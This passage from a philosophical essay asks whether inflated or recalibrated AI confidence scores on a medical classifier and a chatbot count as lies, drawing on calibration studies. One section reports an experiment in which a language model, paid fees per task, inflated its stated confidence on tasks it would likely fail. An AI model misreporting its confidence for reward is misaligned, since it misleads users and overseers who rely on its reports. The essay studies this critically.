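Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) found that an AI helped people less when its confidence scores were wrong. In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, they asked 126 people to identify cities from photographs with help from an AI that was right 70% of the time. Its displayed confidence averaged 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group. The calibrated AI raised participants' accuracy by 11.9 points, the overconfident one by 7.2 and the underconfident one by 6.5. People followed more wrong advice when the scores were inflated and ignored more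 good advice when they were deflated.

The two studies may disagree because their advisers differed in quality. In the first study, the advice on paintings was right 90% of the time and participants alone were right 64% of the time, so almost anything that made people follow the advice would have helped. The gains were also larger in the tasks where the advice was better. In the second study, the AI was right 70% of the time and people alone 65%, so following it more often was much less useful. Also, nobody had fitted the second study's scores to its readers. If this explanation is right, display C may help beginners who use an excellent classifier but harm dermatologists who are about as good as the classifier.

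Only 29% of participants with the underconfident AI and 26% of those with the overconfident one recognised that the scores were wrong. In a second experiment, also with 126 people, the researchers told participants how well calibrated the AI was and gave them feedback during a practice round. About three-quarters then recognised the problem, but their final accuracy did not improve significantly. They also began to distrust the AI's answers, which were as accurate as before.

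People can learn to correct for a wrong scale with enough feedback. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) had 200 participants judge 50 times whether an AI was right, using only its confidence score, and told them the answer each time. Those who saw an overconfident AI improved from 55% correct in the first ten rounds to 87% in the last ten. When Li and Steyvers reversed the scale, so that high scores went with wrong answers, 44% of participants failed to adapt.

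A patient with one mole has no such series to learn from, so her first impression matters more. Li and Steyvers estimate that their participants initially took a score of 50% to mean that the AI was right about 65% of the time. Their average figures also imply that a beginner would take 70% to mean about 77%, and 85% to mean about 86%. Individuals varied widely, and the task was not medical. But an average reader of this kind would already overestimate the chance of cancer from display B, and would overestimate it more from display C.

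The best adjustment also depends on what the developer wants to achieve. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) tested whether people could learn to state better probabilities by watching an AI. Three hundred beginners judged whether white blood cells were cancerous, practised with an AI that was 94% accurate, and then worked alone. One group saw the AI's original scores, which understated its accuracy. Another saw recalibrated scores, and a third saw only the AI's answers.

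Only the group with the original, badly calibrated scores became better calibrated. Their average calibration error, where zero is perfect, fell from 0.063 to about 0.041. They became less certain in general, which helped because most beginners had been too certain, but they did not learn which cells were difficult. *As Confidence Aligns* (2025) also studied how people's confidence in their own answers moves towards the confidence an AI displays.

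A developer who wants people to follow good advice may need to raise the scores, while one who wants to teach them caution may need to lower them. The lesion and the evidence could be the same in both cases, so an adjusted score depends on how the developer wants people to respond as well as on what the photograph shows.

### The same arithmetic in both directions

Changing a score is not wrong in itself, since display B also changes it. A common method is temperature scaling, which divides the log-odds by a constant called the temperature. A score of 0.85 has log-odds of about 1.73. Dividing them by 2 gives 0.87, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.70. This is the two-category version of Pathirana and colleagues' method, which divided all the logits by one constant.

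Developers choose the constant by taking a fresh set of cases with known outcomes and finding the value that gives the scores the lowest average logarithmic penalty (Mattei and Loureiro, *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, 2026). Because the constant is positive, the ranking of the categories and the classifier's accuracy stay the same. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* made the method popular for neural networks, but the statistician David Cox had already used a version of the formula in 1958 to test whether probabilities were calibrated.

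Temperature scaling can also raise scores. If a classifier is too cautious, the best constant is below 1 and moves the scores away from 50%, as recalibration did with the white blood cells. The method can even make a classifier overconfident. If the classifier makes no mistakes on a small set of test cases, pushing every score towards certainty gives the lowest penalty. So the rise in display C's number does not by itself show that anyone acted improperly.

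The developer could produce display C by doubling the log-odds of the corrected score, which turns 70% back into 85%. This would undo the correction, so C would show the same number as A for every photograph.

An adjusted score differs from a recalibrated one in the evidence used to set the constant. For display B, the developer needs only scores and biopsy results. For display C, he also needs to know how readers respond. If a clinic replaced its sceptical doctors with trusting ones but saw the same kinds of lesion as before, the right adjustment for C would change and the right constant for B would not. Outcomes still matter for C if the developer follows Vodrahalli and colleagues, because their method is meant to produce correct final answers, but they affect the number only through a prediction of what readers will do with it.

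A developer can also have the same purpose without changing the score. Suppose he has seen the 70% in the records but leaves display A's raw 85% on the screen because he thinks it will make readers rely on the system. His reason and the number are then the same as in display C. It would be odd to condemn him only if he had first corrected the score and then reversed the correction. The important difference is between a developer who shows 85% without knowing about the 70% and one who shows it for its effect.

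### Whether display C is a message

Display C is arguably no longer a reading, because its number depends on both the lesion and what somebody wants the reader to do. The developer seems to have sent her a message and presented it as a measurement.

Even if display C is not a proper reading, that does not make it an assertion. A seller who winds back an odometer also picks a number for its effect on the buyer, without asserting anything. We would need a further reason to say that the developer asserts the 85%, such as that he is answerable to the patient for it. He may be, but he would be answerable for display B on the same grounds. His purpose makes the accusation more serious, but it does not make the display an assertion.

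The developer also decided less than the word "message" suggests. He chose a rule for all photographs, whereas someone who places a marker on a map by hand chooses its exact spot.

The argument becomes stronger if the adjustment varies from one reader to another. Vodrahalli and colleagues describe an imaginary reader who follows advice only when its stated confidence exceeds her own by a certain margin. Suppose the margin is ten points and the corrected score is 70% for malignant. A doctor who is 55% sure that the lesion is benign will follow the advice at 70%. One who is 65% sure will ignore it unless it exceeds 75%, so the system shows her 76%. The two doctors see different numbers for the same lesion only because their own confidence differs. The adjustment that the researchers tested on real people did not vary in this way.

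However, a score can vary with the reader and still follow outcomes. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (2026) describes Corvelo Benz and Gomez-Rodriguez's explanation of why calibrated scores do not always help. The reader may have information that the AI lacks, and then calibrating the AI on its own inputs is not enough. Their remedy takes the reader's confidence into account. If a doctor has felt the lesion and is worried, her worry is evidence about the lesion, and a score that uses it may match outcomes better. The problem with display C is therefore that it raises the number to change what the doctor does, without new evidence that the lesion is malignant, and not simply that the number depends on her.

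### The same information on another scale

A defender of the reading view can reply that display C carries the same information as display B. The rule is fixed and never changes the order of the scores, so anyone who knows it can work backwards from 85% to 70%. Similarly, a temperature in Fahrenheit carries the same information as one in Celsius, and nobody considers it dishonest to report the higher number.

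This reply is right about the mathematics, but screens usually show whole percentages. If the developer doubles the log-odds, every corrected score of 94% or more appears as 100%, and nobody can recover the original from the screen. Patients with a 6% chance of a benign lesion would see the same figure as patients with almost no chance of one.

The more serious problem is the percent sign on the display. A thermometer that shows 102 for a feverish child is accurate if the label reads "°F" and badly wrong if it reads "°C". Similarly, with a percent sign beside "malignant", 85 means 85 in every 100. The developer could have invented a scale and called the result "alert level 85", but presumably did not because an unfamiliar scale would influence readers less. Display C influences readers because they already know its scale, so the developer cannot defend it by saying that the number belongs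 to a different one.

Li and Steyvers found that few readers take percentages exactly at face value. A score adjusted to compensate for this would still be wrong, just as a road sign would be wrong if it gave false distances because people misjudge kilometres. If most people came to understand "85%" on medical displays as "about 70%", the meaning of the label might change. But no such convention exists, and one could hardly develop while each company adjusted its scores differently and kept the adjustment secret.

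Speedometers that overstate a car's speed are a better precedent for display C, since their label still reads "km/h". But a speedometer errs only upward, which makes drivers slow down. Doubling the log-odds moves scores away from 50% in both directions. A patient whose lesion has a 30% chance of being malignant would see about 15%, and might decline a biopsy she would otherwise have had. A company could raise only the scores above 50%, but overstating the risk of cancer can also cause harm by leading to unnecessary operations.

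The percent sign does not settle whether anyone asserts the score. On the third view, a company that labels its scores as percentages makes a general claim about how often predictions with those scores come true, and in display C it knows the claim is false. On the reading view, the label is part of the instrument, like the degree marks on a thermometer. Someone who deliberately misplaces those marks makes a misleading thermometer, but this alone does not mean he asserts each temperature it shows.

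### When the AI system does the adjusting

In the cases above, a person chose the adjustment. In *The Confidence Game*, Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026) studied a language model that could adjust its own reports. The model played an agent that earned a fee whenever a user gave it a task. The researchers told it how likely it was to succeed, and it then reported either high or low confidence. It reported high confidence on 98% of the tasks it would probably complete, but also on 56% of those it would probably fail.

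No reader can fully undo this distortion, because the model gave the same report for tasks with good and bad prospects. If the two kinds of task were equally common, more than a third of the high reports would concern tasks that the model would probably fail. Using mathematical models of users, the researchers calculated that a user who took the reports at face value would lose 68% of what she could have gained from an honest agent. About 71% of this loss came from missing information, which even a perfectly rational user who knew the model's habits could not recover.

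The researchers also gave the model real math questions without telling it how likely it was to be right. The model was already overconfident when they simply asked for its confidence. When it could earn fees, the gap between its average confidence and its accuracy doubled from 9.6 to 19.2 points. The difference between its confidence in right and wrong answers fell by about half.

This evidence is relevant to display D. If a chatbot writes "I am 85% sure" because such answers keep people using it, the figure can be raised without any developer having decided to raise it. The experiment also comes closer to insincerity than anything a classifier does, because the model's instructions gave it the correct probability and it usually chose the report it expected to bring a higher payoff. But having a number in its instructions is not obviously the same as having a credence. The model was also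 playing a game, and people who bluff at poker are not usually called liars. The results show that a chatbot's stated confidence can respond to incentives, which makes it a less reliable reading, but they do not show that the chatbot lies.

### Verdicts on the four displays

The table shows what follows from each view if that view is correct.

| Display | The score is a reading | The AI system asserts it | The developer or deployer asserts it |
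|---|---|---|---|
| A: raw score, 85% | No assertion, so no lie | The system's assertion; not a lie | The company's assertion; a lie if it knows the records |
| B: corrected score, 70% | No assertion, so no lie | The system's assertion; a lie only if its credence is the network's 0.85 | The company's assertion; not a lie |
| C: score raised to 85% | No assertion, so no lie | The system's assertion; a lie only if its credence is the corrected 0.70 | The company's assertion; a lie on Sorensen's definition |
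| D: "I am 85% sure" | No assertion, so no lie | The chatbot's assertion; a lie if its credence is clearly different | The company's assertion if it stands behind the diagnosis; a lie if it also knows the figure is wrong |

For display A, the disagreement is about what the company knows. The classifier's only figure is 0.85, but a company that has seen the records has a better one, and on the third view it lies by showing 0.85 instead.

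The score in display B could be called a lie only if the AI system is what asserts it and the developer's correction does not count as part of that system.

Display C would be a lie by the system only if that correction is part of the system and the later adjustment is not, so that the system holds 0.70 and displays 85%. Even then, it seems wrong to blame the system. If an interpreter translates a doctor's "70%" as "85%", the doctor has not lied to the patient. The developer is like the interpreter, which is a reason to prefer the third view of this display to the second.

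On the third view, display C is a lie by Sorensen's definition. The traditional definition also requires an intention to be believed. The method of Vodrahalli and colleagues is designed to find whatever number leads to the best final answers, regardless of what readers think it means, and not to make them believe it. A developer who uses the method may therefore not be lying by the traditional definition, but he would struggle to explain to a patient why he showed her a figure he knew was wrong.

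For display D, the views differ mostly on who is speaking. The chatbot is the most natural candidate, but nobody has shown that it has a credence to misstate. The company is a candidate only if it offers the chatbot for diagnosis. Someone who holds the reading view must say that a bad instrument has produced a first-person sentence.

### If nobody asserts the score

If nobody asserts the score, nobody has lied in display C or broken the truth, knowledge or sincerity norms for assertion. Critics can still say that the display is badly calibrated and that the developer knew it. But both complaints apply equally to a developer who has read the records and leaves display A unchanged.

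Instead of calling the developer a liar, we might call display C "bullshit", the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for talk that is indifferent to truth. *The Polite Liar* (DeVilling 2025) applies the idea to chatbots and argues that bullshit does not need a person who intends it. It defines bullshit as occurring when an assertion's force depends on the impression it makes rather than on the evidence. This definition seems to fit display C, but only if someone asserts the score. The developer is also not indifferent to truth, because he needs the correct 70% to work out how far to raise it, and he may want the reader's final judgement to be true. Frankfurt's idea better fits a company that raises every score to sell more biopsies and never checks the outcomes.

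The developer can be accused of tampering whether or not the score is an assertion, because he replaced a number that tracked outcomes with one he fitted to readers' behaviour. If he leaves display A alone for the same reason, it is harder to call that tampering, since he has not altered it.

The developer can also still be accused of deception, possibly for both displays. He expects the percent sign to make readers treat the number as an ordinary probability, and he knows that it is not one. A distrustful reader may still end up with an accurate view of her lesion, but she then has a false belief about the display, because she does not know that somebody adjusted the number for people like her. Someone who sets her own alarm clock ten minutes fast also benefits from a wrong reading, but she knows the reading is wrong and chose to make it so.

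Display C can also harm people the developer did not design it for. A patient who takes the number at face value will think her risk is 15 points higher than the records support. If she would accept surgery at 80% but not at 70%, the adjustment changes her decision. The score may also end up in her medical file, where another doctor or program will treat it as a probability. The average reader's improved accuracy does not answer her complaint, but it still counts in favour of display C, whether or not the score is an assertion.

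Li and colleagues ask whether well-intentioned manipulation of confidence scores should be allowed, and call for an industry standard. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* proposes that developers keep the calibrated probability available and make any adjustment explicit. A screen might show "70%" beside a separate signal designed to get the reader's attention. This would address the objection that the adjustment is deceptive, but the adjustment might then lose its effect. When Li and colleagues told participants that the AI was overconfident and gave them feedback, their rate of adopting its advice fell from 70% to 46%. The inflated scores then raised accuracy by 8.0 points, compared with 12.5 for calibrated scores. But those scores were just ten points too high on average, and were not designed to help readers who knew about the adjustment.
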